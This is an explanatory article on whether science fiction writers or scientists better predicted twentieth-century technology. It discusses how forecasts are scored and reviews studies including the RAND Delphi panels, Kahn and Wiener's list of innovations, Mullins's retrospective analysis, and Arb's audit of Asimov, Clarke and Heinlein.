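# Did science fiction writers or scientists better predict twentieth-century technology?

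## Who is being compared, and how a prediction is scored

Technological forecasting means predicting what people will be able to build, when they will build it and how it will change their lives. Novelists, scientists, engineers, journalists and politicians have published such forecasts since the late nineteenth century, and enough time has passed to check much of what they wrote about the twentieth. Jules Verne is popularly credited with predicting the submarine, H. G. Wells the atomic bomb and Arthur C. Clarke the communications satellite. Eminent scientists have a reputation for dismissing machines that engineers built a few years later. Most of the evidence in circulation on whether this contrast is real is poor.

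Arguments about forecasting usually rely on lists of examples. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, observed that people who think long-range forecasting feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Both can draw their examples from the same record. The SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction* entry lists many successes, from Wells's tanks of 1903 to Rudyard Kipling's transatlantic airmail of 1905, but says the list "proves very little" because a dozen predictions went wrong for each one that came true, a ratio based on an editor's impression rather than a count. Lists of successes tend to omit stories such as Isaac Asimov's "Everest", in which no climber would ever conquer the mountain. According to the magazine Big Issue, the story appeared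 seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had reached the top.

### Three groups with shared members

Speculative fiction means novels and stories set in an imagined future or built on imagined technology, including science fiction and the earlier "scientific romance". A working scientist is someone who held a job in research, engineering or invention when they made the forecast. Some are builders, who work on the technology in question, and others are outside experts, who are eminent in a different field. An essayist is someone who forecasts in non-fiction but is not a working scientist, such as a journalist, a politician, or a novelist writing articles.

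Many forecasters belong in more than one group. Wells studied biology before turning to fiction, and Asimov was a biochemist. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out much of the early theory of spaceflight in Russia, also wrote stories to teach people about it. Nevil Shute spent years as an aeronautical engineer and then published *No Highway* (1948), a novel about metal fatigue in aircraft, shortly before such fatigue caused several planes to crash. New World Encyclopedia's *Science Fiction* names Robert Forward, Gregory Benford and Charles Sheffield among the later novelists who were also working scientists.

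Clarke belonged to all three groups at different times. In 1945 he was an electronics officer in the Royal Air Force with a background in radar, writing for an engineering magazine. In 1951 he published *Prelude to Space*, a novel that includes a televised Moon landing. By the 1960s he was writing essays about the year 2000. It therefore makes more sense to classify each forecast by date and genre than to classify the person. The choice affects the result because Clarke's satellite article, perhaps the most famous success of any science fiction writer, was nonfiction.

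Fiction is also hard to score because a story seldom asserts anything about the real future. The SF Encyclopedia notes that the genre emphasizes what could happen, and that few of its writers think of themselves as prophets. A scorer can reasonably ask whether an imagined machine proved possible and whether it looked as the author described it, but holding a novelist to the date in the story is harder to justify.

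### Four parts of one forecast

A forecast can have four parts: feasibility (whether anyone can build the device), timing (when it will arrive), form (what it will be like) and consequence (what it will do to society). Each part needs a separate score because a forecast can do much better on one than on another, as Clarke's satellite forecast did.

Clarke sketched the idea in a reader's letter, *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), which *Wireless World* published in February 1945, and worked it out in the same magazine that October. His article, *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (1945), showed that a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre orbits in exactly 24 hours. Above the equator it would stay over one spot, and three such satellites could relay radio and television to the whole globe. The scheme needed rockets only twice as fast as those already being designed, and he estimated that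 a broadcast service would need about 1.2 kilowatts of power. He was right that the scheme was feasible. According to Whalen's NASA history, *Communications Satellites*, the first Syncom satellite reached a 24-hour orbit in 1963, and the first commercial one, Early Bird, followed in 1965.

Clarke's timing was poor. His letter placed the relay stations "perhaps half a century ahead", or around 1995, which was about thirty years too late. He also expected a small satellite carrying instruments, probably within five or ten years. Sputnik launched nearly thirteen years after the letter, so that prediction was slightly too early.

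Clarke got the form of the satellites largely wrong. He described crewed stations with living quarters, laboratories and a regular supply rocket, but the satellites that flew had no crew. Mirrors would power the stations by heating the boiler of a steam engine, though he allowed that photoelectric devices might use sunlight more directly. Later accounts attribute his errors to vacuum tubes. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) gives their unreliability as a reason for his fifty-year estimate, and CBS News says he included crews because the tubes would need replacing. Neither explanation appears in the letter or the article.

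Clarke's predictions about the consequences of satellites are harder to score. He thought it "hardly worth while" to put much effort into long-distance relay chains on the ground, and expected local networks to remain in use for perhaps 20 to 30 years. Satellites did have the advantage at first. Early Bird had almost ten times the capacity of the submarine telephone cables at about a tenth of the price, and Whalen reports that the price gap lasted until the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable in the late 1980s. Cable then began to regain the advantage. By the early 1960s Clarke had grown more cautious, writing in American Heritage that nobody can foresee the full impact of an invention.

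A lenient judge could reasonably score this forecast as correct, and a strict one could reasonably score it as wrong. Forecasts may often be partly right in this way. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count of predictions, rates past futurists as good at judging what was feasible but poor at predicting dates, social effects and which products would sell. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, counted predictions and found that those about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself.

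### Hit rates and base rates

The simplest score is the hit rate, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of correct plus incorrect ones. It leaves out ambiguous predictions, and this can change the score a good deal. Suppose a writer made 30 predictions, of which 12 came true, 8 failed and 10 are ambiguous. The hit rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the ambiguous ones count as failures, it drops to 40%.

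Weather forecasters use "hit rate" to mean something else. In a verification guide from the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, it is the share of actual events that were forecast. The guide's invented year of rain forecasts has 105 rainy days, 82 of them forecast, and 38 dry days for which rain was forecast. The hit rate is 82 out of 105, or 78%, while 68% of the 120 rain forecasts came true. Rain that nobody predicted lowers only the first figure. Audits of old technology forecasts nearly always use the second kind of figure because they start from what a person wrote, so they don't penalize a forecaster for never mentioning antibiotics or the home computer.

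A hit rate means little without a base rate, which is how often claims of the same kind come true, whoever makes them. The classic example is Sergeant John Finley, who began issuing tornado forecasts in 1884 for regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. He was right in 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts tabulated in the WMO guide, but a critic pointed out that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's tornado warnings were still informative. Of the 100 he issued, 28 came true, while tornadoes struck on fewer than 2% of all the occasions, so a tornado was about fifteen times as likely when he warned of one as it was overall.

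The same arithmetic applies to people who forecast technology. Suppose forecaster A makes ten claims of a kind that succeeds 80% of the time and gets eight right, while forecaster B makes ten claims of a kind that succeeds 10% of the time and gets four right. A has twice B's hit rate but only matched the expected score of eight, whereas B got four times the expected score of one. Dividing hits by expected hits does favour people who attempt hard predictions, since even a perfect ten would have put A only a quarter above expectation. B is still the better person to consult about unlikely inventions, provided that the four hits were not luck.

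Nobody knows the base rate for a real forecast from 1900, or exactly which claims count as "of the same kind". Scorers instead rate difficulty, meaning how far a prediction departed from what informed people expected at the time. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a five-point scale that the research firm Arb used on Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A 1 is something already generally known, a 2 was expert consensus, a 3 is speculative but on trend, a 4 is above trend or unusually detailed, and a 5 had no trend to go on. These scores are judgments and can change. Arb lowered one of Clarke's 1964 predictions, about instant contact by satellite, to a 3 after Karnofsky had drafted his essay, and Karnofsky still thinks it deserved a higher score.

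The answer also depends on who counts as informed. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites* traces the stationary orbit to a 1929 book by Herman Potočnik, which Clarke cited. So the small circle of rocket enthusiasts already knew about the orbit in 1945, but Clarke expected many readers of a radio magazine to find his plan to use it for communication "too farfetched to be taken very seriously".

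A prediction's horizon is the number of years between when it was made and the date it is about. Predictions with longer horizons are usually harder, so a fair comparison has to match horizons. Many old predictions don't give a date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This is workable for a large collection, though the horizon assigned to any single prediction is arbitrary.

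### Scoring probabilities

Two more measures apply only when a forecaster states a probability. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

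The score comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by hedging. His original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, double the usual modern figure. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.19, while a person who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Calibration alone is not enough, because the second person would have been perfectly calibrated without identifying when rain was more likely. Brier also tabulated 85 real forecasts, and it rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

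Novelists do not give probabilities for the events they imagine, and scientists of the period rarely published them for their predictions. For most of the twentieth century, the only measures available are therefore the share of predictions that came true and someone's opinion of how hard they were to make.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is the distortion that arises when people collect only the memorable hits or blunders. Someone with no insight who makes ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being right, will match Forecaster B by getting four or more right about 1.3% of the time. Among a thousand such forecasters, roughly thirteen will do as well as B, and later writers remember those thirteen.

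Speculative fiction is especially likely to match inventions by chance because there is so much of it. If each story had one chance in a thousand of describing something close to a given future invention, the chance of at least one match among 5,000 independent stories would be over 99%. The historian Everett Bleiler found eighteen early stories that anticipated television. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* argued that the pulp magazines' output was large and varied enough to supply a plausible fit for almost any invention. Another replied that respectable predictions are even more numerous, so the problem applies to scientists too. Lists of scientists' predictions mostly collect blunders, which any profession that publishes a great deal will sometimes make.

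A science fiction author writing in Scientific American's *Science Fiction* says that most fictional hits are accidents. The astronomer Elizabeth Stanway, in the University of Warwick's *Prescience, Prediction, Extrapolation and Inspiration* (2026), argues that the successes came from reasoning forward from known physics and existing trends. She adds that some stories helped to bring about what they described, as when designers modelled flip-open phones on the communicators in *Star Trek*. If Stanway is right, some of the celebrated hits were easier than they look, and a few influenced the technology more than they predicted it. Distinguishing luck, extrapolation and influence requires examining the failures as well as the hits.

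The remedy is to choose forecasters by a rule that ignores how accurate their predictions were. Karnofsky chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction because the group already had that name, and had Arb score only their non-fiction, which is not what made them famous. The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Neither rule is perfect, because a striking success may help put a person on such a list.

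### Why old forecasts teach so little

Even a fair sample of predictions may not teach us much. Muehlhauser looked for studies that checked large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and commissioned another. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

Much of the difficulty in scoring predictions comes from their wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. A 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is harder, because the growth of the internet makes it true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that could have been used to check it gave substantially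 different figures, and one of them counted from age 15.

Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Karnofsky is less troubled by this than Muehlhauser. He distinguishes overconfidence from an inability to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and thinks past forecasters were mainly overconfident.

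Muehlhauser also found that most of the exercises lacked a usable baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend, so we can only guess how difficult the forecasts were. Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear. As far as he could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Where one method seemed to beat another, the lack of a randomised design made it hard to say why. He doubted how far the results would apply to his own foundation's forecasts, which dealt with other subjects and used other methods.

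These faults do not affect novelists and scientists equally. Vague wording makes anyone's predictions harder to score, though probably a novelist's more than an engineer's. Their incentives also differed, since magazines paid writers for good stories and engineers had professional reputations to protect. The missing baseline is the biggest problem for a comparison, because each forecaster chose what to forecast, and an engineer's lighter engine in five years is not as difficult to predict as a novelist's voyage to the Moon.

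Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies come closest to avoiding these problems, because many people gave probabilities on the same precisely worded questions. But the studies mostly concern politics and economics, and most questions in the later of Tetlock's two large projects covered periods of one to six months. Nobody gave novelists and scientists a common list of questions in 1900 or 1950, so people who already know how things turned out have to judge the difficulty of each claim.

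## Studies that scored many forecasters at once

Several researchers have counted how many forecasts in large, old collections came true, which reduces the selection effects that distort lists of examples. None of these studies sampled novels or stories, so they can show how often scientists and other experts were right and whether expertise helped, but not whether novelists would have done better.

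### Experts and non-experts

Wise came closest to addressing who predicts best, because he compared people with technical expertise to people without it. He checked predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 against what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. That count is generous, because it includes predictions that were still incomplete more than three decades after they were made.

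General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was not related to it at all. "One expert (or non-expert) appears to be as good a predictor as another," Wise wrote. On this evidence, people building a technology predicted its future no better than outside experts, even though they knew more about what engineers were trying and what stood in their way.

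Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. This counts against the popular views that eminent sceptics were usually wrong and that enthusiasts were usually wrong, because the kind of prediction each group made should then have done worse than the other kind.

Each forecaster here also chose what to predict, so equal hit rates don't necessarily mean equal skill. The sample was entirely American, so it leaves out Wells and the other Europeans who wrote about the future in those years.

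Vyse (1997), a psychologist at Connecticut College, compared predictions by experts and psychics. The experts were right 16% of the time and the psychics 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting partial hits raised the rates to 35% and 14%, a significant difference. The experts made an average of 7.3 predictions each and the psychics 13.3, so both groups averaged only about one clear hit per person.

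Isaac Asimov, whom Vyse counted as an expert, had no clear hits in seven predictions. Someone with a 16% chance of a clear hit on each of seven predictions would also have none about 30% of the time, so Asimov's score is weak evidence about his forecasting ability and even weaker evidence about that of novelists in general.

### The RAND panels

Most of the other studies scored forecasts made by institutions. In 1937 a committee under the sociologist William Ogburn wrote a 450,000-word report on technological trends for the US government. Organised forecasting grew after the Second World War, mainly because the American government wanted to know which technologies would be important militarily. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* dates the modern practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a report that a committee of experts wrote for the Army Air Forces in 1945.

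In a committee, a dominant member can sway the rest, irrelevant talk can affect the outcome, and people may agree because the group expects it. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, developed the Delphi method to avoid these problems. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and without meeting, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. After several rounds, the median answer becomes the group's answer.

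*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a large early survey of forecasters. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and each questionnaire typically drew 14 or 15 replies per panel.

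The science panel first listed 49 inventions that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. In the second round, each member estimated the probability that an item would arrive in each of several future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to find the year by which that member gave the item a 50 percent chance of having arrived. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975 and the middle half of the answers fell between 1972 and 1988, which was close enough to count as a consensus. Where the panel disagreed more, its members saw the majority view, gave reasons if they differed from it, and estimated again.

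The panel's answers could change greatly between rounds. Its median date for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise between rounds, and the membership of the panel had changed, so they could only guess at the cause. The range of answers also narrowed, but such agreement does not mean that the group has learned anything about the future. The National Academies noted that some researchers think the emphasis on consensus suppresses useful information.

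Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into short descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000. By 1984 the Moon would have a permanent base, and astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus. Satellites would relay messages around the world, machines would translate languages, and doctors would routinely transplant organs. By 2000 people would have landed on Mars, fusion reactors would supply power, and regional weather control would be past the experimental stage.

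The satellites and the transplants arrived on time, but the Moon base, the voyages to the planets, fusion power and weather control did not. Automatic translation was still crude in 1984. The panels also dated some developments much too late. Electronic delivery of newspapers and magazines to the home appears only among the conceivable features of the world in 2100, but newspapers were publishing on the web in the 1990s.

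The experts expected birth control to slow population growth and forecast about 5.1 billion people in 2000. Gordon and Helmer noted that this was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the experts had adjusted the trend downward by far too much.

The two authors did not claim that the predictions were reliable. They accepted that the method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, and wrote that "a wiser group of experimenters" would have done better.

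### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Three years later Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. Kahn was a military strategist who had worked at RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. The book drew on five years of work at the institute and made Kahn the best-known futurist of the period. It lists 100 technical innovations that the two men considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

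Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists score the list after the century ended, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Muehlhauser (2017) explained the procedure in an essay that predates the review discussed above. Eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 ("Not Yet") meant one that might still come true. A 4 ("Oops") meant the prediction was wrong, and a 5 ("What?") meant it was so wrong that the judges wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

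About 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years. The other two were nuclear explosives for uses such as mining and power generation, and an affordable ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

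This rule can fail a forecast that most judges thought had come true. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. It needs at least one "Bingo" to offset the "Not Yet". The scale also combines accuracy with how impressive the judges found the prediction. A simple majority vote would probably have given Kahn and Wiener a higher score, though judges disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which would be hard to score under any rule.

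Muehlhauser was more concerned with how confident the two men had been. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely to succeed before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or that they considered 90 to 95 of them likely, with "likely" meaning a probability of perhaps 65% to 90%.

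A second list in the book supports the first reading. Kahn and Wiener described its 25 "less likely" possibilities as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If everything on this list was less likely than everything on the main one, they must have given each of the original 100 a chance above 83%. On that reading they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45, which Muehlhauser called extreme overconfidence. They were overconfident even on the milder reading, since a 65% chance for each implies about 65 successes.

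The book's subtitle calls it "a framework for speculation", and Muehlhauser conceded that its authors were ambiguous about how far they meant to forecast at all. But the book called the 100 items on its list "very likely", and more than half of them failed. The hit rate is harder to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they thought of the same items.

### Trend lines against expert opinion

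Both projects relied on people's judgment. A forecaster can instead measure how fast something has been improving and extend the curve, a method called quantitative trend analysis. Two studies compared the results of these approaches across many documents.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a forecast's accuracy depended on its method, its time horizon or seven other attributes. The project behind the paper covered 300 technology forecasts. Only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

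Expert opinion did best in this study on one measure, producing the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, though the dates were often wrong. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when. If this is right, it matters a good deal for a comparison with fiction, because novelists are also most fairly judged on whether they predicted what was feasible.

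*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a larger study by the same consultancy, did not confirm this. The study, conducted for Open Philanthropy, checked forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The foundation chose 17 documents from governments, industry bodies and research institutes, but one contained no original forecasts. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts, including some about population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435 and excluded 12 extreme cases from the statistical tests.

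A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 looked ten years ahead, so it succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside that range.

The table shows results for the five methods with a reasonable number of forecasts, excluding extreme cases. Models simulate linked quantities such as population and food supply, while in gaming and scenarios, forecasters work through imagined courses of events. The timing error covers only events that happened.

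| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened at all | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Expert opinion came last on every measure. Only a third of the events that experts predicted had happened at all, half the share for quantitative trends. Fye and colleagues' work would suggest the opposite. Expert forecasts were also less punctual than those from either kind of trend analysis, by a statistically significant margin. Quantitative trends did not significantly outperform models or qualitative trends.

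All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND report, by Gordon and Helmer, so the result doesn't show that experts forecast badly in general. The qualitative trend forecasts also came from one document, by NASA. Only three documents used quantitative trends, and their accuracy varied widely. NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right 68% of the time, a United Nations study of urban and rural populations 43%, and a United Nations forecast for agriculture 20%. With that much variation within one method, a different choice of documents could have changed the ranking.

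The methods were also used for different kinds of prediction. A forecaster can extend a curve only for something that people already measure, such as the population of cities. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel for breakthroughs, and the panel had to put dates on artificial life and on drugs that raise intelligence, for which no curve existed. Most of the famous predictions in fiction, such as Wells's atomic bomb and Verne's Moon voyage, are of this harder kind, and trend analysis would have been of little use for them when they were new.

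Technology was not especially hard to forecast in this collection. Mullins counted 47 successes among 128 technology forecasts (37%), compared with 41% for population and 18% for the economy. Kahn and Wiener's document scored 12 out of 32 (37.5%), somewhat below the 45% that Albright's panel gave their list of innovations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 32 forecasts included some about population and the labour force and had to meet the timing rule.

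### How the scoring rule affected the results

The way Mullins and her team dated the expert forecasts may also have lowered their scores. They treated "by 1984" as a prediction for the year 1984. A forecast of that kind from 1964 had a 20-year horizon and a six-year margin, so it succeeded only if the event happened between 1978 and 1990. If the event happened earlier, the forecast counted as a failure.

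This matters because Gordon and Helmer's descriptions of 1984 and 2000 were snapshots of what would exist in those years, and the panels' own dates were often earlier. For example, the science panel's median date for general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases was 1994, but Mullins gives the predicted date as 2000, the year of the snapshot. The panel expected effective and inexpensive contraception by 1970, and the 1984 snapshot includes it. If a scorer took the date from the snapshot, contraception that arrived in 1970, when the panel expected it, would count as 14 years off and therefore wrong.

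The data fit the pattern this mistake would produce. When events in the expert forecasts did happen, they came on average about six years before the assigned date, while the average gap for each of the other main methods was within a year and a half of zero. Mullins treats early arrival as a sign of pessimism. Some of the pessimism may be real, but some of the gap probably comes from treating the latest date a forecast allowed as the date it predicted.

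The panels' median dates marked the point at which an event was as likely to come later as sooner, not the particular year in which it was predicted to happen. For fusion power, the middle half of the panel's estimates ranged from 1980 to 2000. An event could fall well outside a 30% margin without contradicting any forecaster who had been suitably uncertain.

One scoring decision looks plainly wrong. The RAND weapons panel predicted a cheap, lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers, and the checkers matched it to the bazooka of 1942, which made the forecast 42 years late. The original entry specifies silent, plastic projectiles that a soldier could light with a match, which does not describe a bazooka. Those details were lost when the prediction was shortened before scoring. Mullins acknowledged that her researchers suspected they were misreading such items, and she left this one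 out of the statistical tests.

The same rule obscures the effect of time, because the margin for error grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast can miss the event by up to three years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast can miss by nine. Mullins found that 34% of forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded, as did 34% of those for 11 to 20 years and 37% of those for longer periods, and concluded that no horizon was more accurate than another. Similar success rates under this rule mean that the longer forecasts were much less precise, which fits Fye and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead.

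A similar problem affects the baseline. To test whether the methods were better than guessing, Mullins calculated how often dates picked at random would be right. The longest forecast in the trimmed data was for 36 years ahead and the largest error was 23 years, so the event could fall anywhere in a 59-year period. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, counting the target year and three years on each side, so the chance of hitting it is 7 divided by 59, or about 12%. At 36 years the window is 22.6 years wide and the chance is 38%. Mullins used the average over all horizons from one to 36 years, 21%, for every method.

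A single figure is unfair when some methods were used mainly for long forecasts. By the same calculation, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as a guesser. Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 37% of the time, which is much less impressive because a guesser's chance of success over that period is between 23% and 38%.

The imaginary guesser also has an unfair advantage, because every event it guesses about is assumed to happen within the 59 years. Only about 56% of the events in the real forecasts had happened when the researchers checked, so someone who put random dates on those events would have been right about 12% of the time instead of 21%.

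The third objection points the other way. Nobody who knows anything about a subject guesses at random, so beating a random guesser on easy questions is not an achievement. One forecast in the collection, for example, was that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000, which anyone with an atlas could have predicted.

Mullins also reported that all the methods beat guessing, which her test could not show. She tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and when she found no evidence that it was, she concluded that it was better. That conclusion is reasonable for trend analysis and models, because their success rates are high enough. But the experts' success rate was 17%, lower than the guesser's 21%, though not significantly.

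An appendix to the study gives a different result for the experts, with 9 successes out of 61 and a probability of 0.04 that a guesser would do as badly, which would make them significantly worse than chance. But 0.04 is correct for a guesser who is right 25% of the time. At the stated 21%, the probability is about 0.15, so the data do not support that claim either.

### Computing as an exception

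Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct. None of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, health, defence and materials, exceeded 50%. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they could not tell why from their data.

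Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already following strong trends in 1967 and kept following them for decades. The best-known trend is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, which Gordon Moore described in 1965. If the cost of computing keeps falling at a steady rate, a forecaster needs little imagination to see that businesses will use computers everywhere. Much of the 80% may therefore be due to how unusually predictable the technology was, rather than to the forecasters' foresight.

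Spaceflight shows the risk of extrapolating from a trend. Gordon and Helmer's space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years, which the two men attributed to a firm timetable of planned missions. The panel expected the programme to continue to the Moon and Mars at roughly its existing pace, but the United States stopped sending people to the Moon in 1972. In the mid-1960s, progress in rockets could have looked as impressive on a graph as progress in computers. As the National Academies pointed out, extrapolation depends on the forces driving a trend, and it can fail when they change.

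*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems. The forecasters had professional reasons to be accurate, but they were writing after the Cold War about the present century, so their forecasts add little about the period in which Wells, Asimov and Clarke made their names. The available evidence on those writers consists of audits that each cover one person's predictions.

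## Audits of single forecasters: Wells, Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil

In 1901 Wells published *Anticipations*, a non-fiction book about how machinery and science would change life in the coming century. Crabtree scored its predictions in 2007 and judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% very accurate. Both figures are well above the scores in the studies of experts, where fewer than half of the predictions usually came true. But Crabtree was a single reader who already knew the outcomes, and a stricter one might have given much lower scores. The 80% also includes 20 percentage points for predictions that were only partly right. Partial credit more than doubled the experts' score in Vyse's study, so it would be unfair to compare Wells's 80% with a figure that counts only clear hits.

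### How Arb scored three novelists

In 2022 Arb completed a larger and much better documented audit of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Karnofsky commissioned it because critics of his long-range arguments about artificial intelligence had asked how well earlier thinkers had done. He wanted people who had given reasonable thought to the future of technology rather than, say, population, and whose fame did not depend on being right. Before choosing the three novelists, he had glanced at a few articles about their good and bad predictions, but he says he did not look into anyone else and reject them. One reader suggested that people may forget novelists whose imagined futures soon look absurd, in which case the choice would still favour good forecasters.

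Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, which made up about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its staff searched the files with pattern-matching software and by hand, and contractors helped score the hundreds of predictions they found. Each prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. The scorers also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5 and classed it as purely about what technology could do, about technology and the economy, or about technology and culture. They dropped predictions that had nothing to do with technology.

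Arb's scoring sheet combines these judgements into a single number by multiplying correctness (1 for a hit, 0.5 for an ambiguous case, 0 for a miss), the difficulty rating divided by five, a weight for closeness to technology (1, 0.66 or 0.33), and the base-10 logarithm of the horizon in years. A correct, purely technological prediction of difficulty 3 with a 33-year horizon scores 1 × 0.6 × 1 × 1.52, or 0.91. Doubling the horizon to 66 years would raise the score only to 1.09. These weights have no obvious advantage over others, and Karnofsky used simple counts in his tables instead.

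Keeping fiction out of the audit was difficult. Clarke's *July 20, 2019* (1986) is non-fiction but contains imagined scenes from the future. Arb took a prediction of flying cars partly from a joke about teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers", and a prediction of hormone therapy against death from the story of a fictional patient. It marked both predictions wrong.

### The hit rates

The table shows Karnofsky's counts, which exclude the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead. Difficult predictions are those rated 4 or 5. The last row includes only difficult predictions that were purely about technology and had a definite date.

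| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |
| Technology only | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 110 of 216 (51%) |
| Difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |
| Difficult, technology only, dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |

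These figures leave out 69 ambiguous predictions and near misses. Counting them all as failures lowers the combined hit rate from 44% to 37%. Clarke made 71% of the predictions with a clear outcome, so the combined rate mostly reflects his record.

The novelists' 44% is close to what professional forecasters achieved. Albright's panel gave Kahn and Wiener 45%, and Mullins counted 37% of her technology forecasts as successes. The scoring rules differed too much for a ranking, but these numbers give no sign that novelists writing non-fiction did much better or worse than research institutes.

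Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive because about half of his predictions came true and many were not obvious. He rates Clarke as solid overall, though a little hard to judge, and Heinlein as "pretty unserious and inaccurate". The overall hit rates only weakly support this ranking, because a gap as large as the one between Asimov's and Heinlein's scores would arise by chance about one time in six if the two were equally good forecasters.

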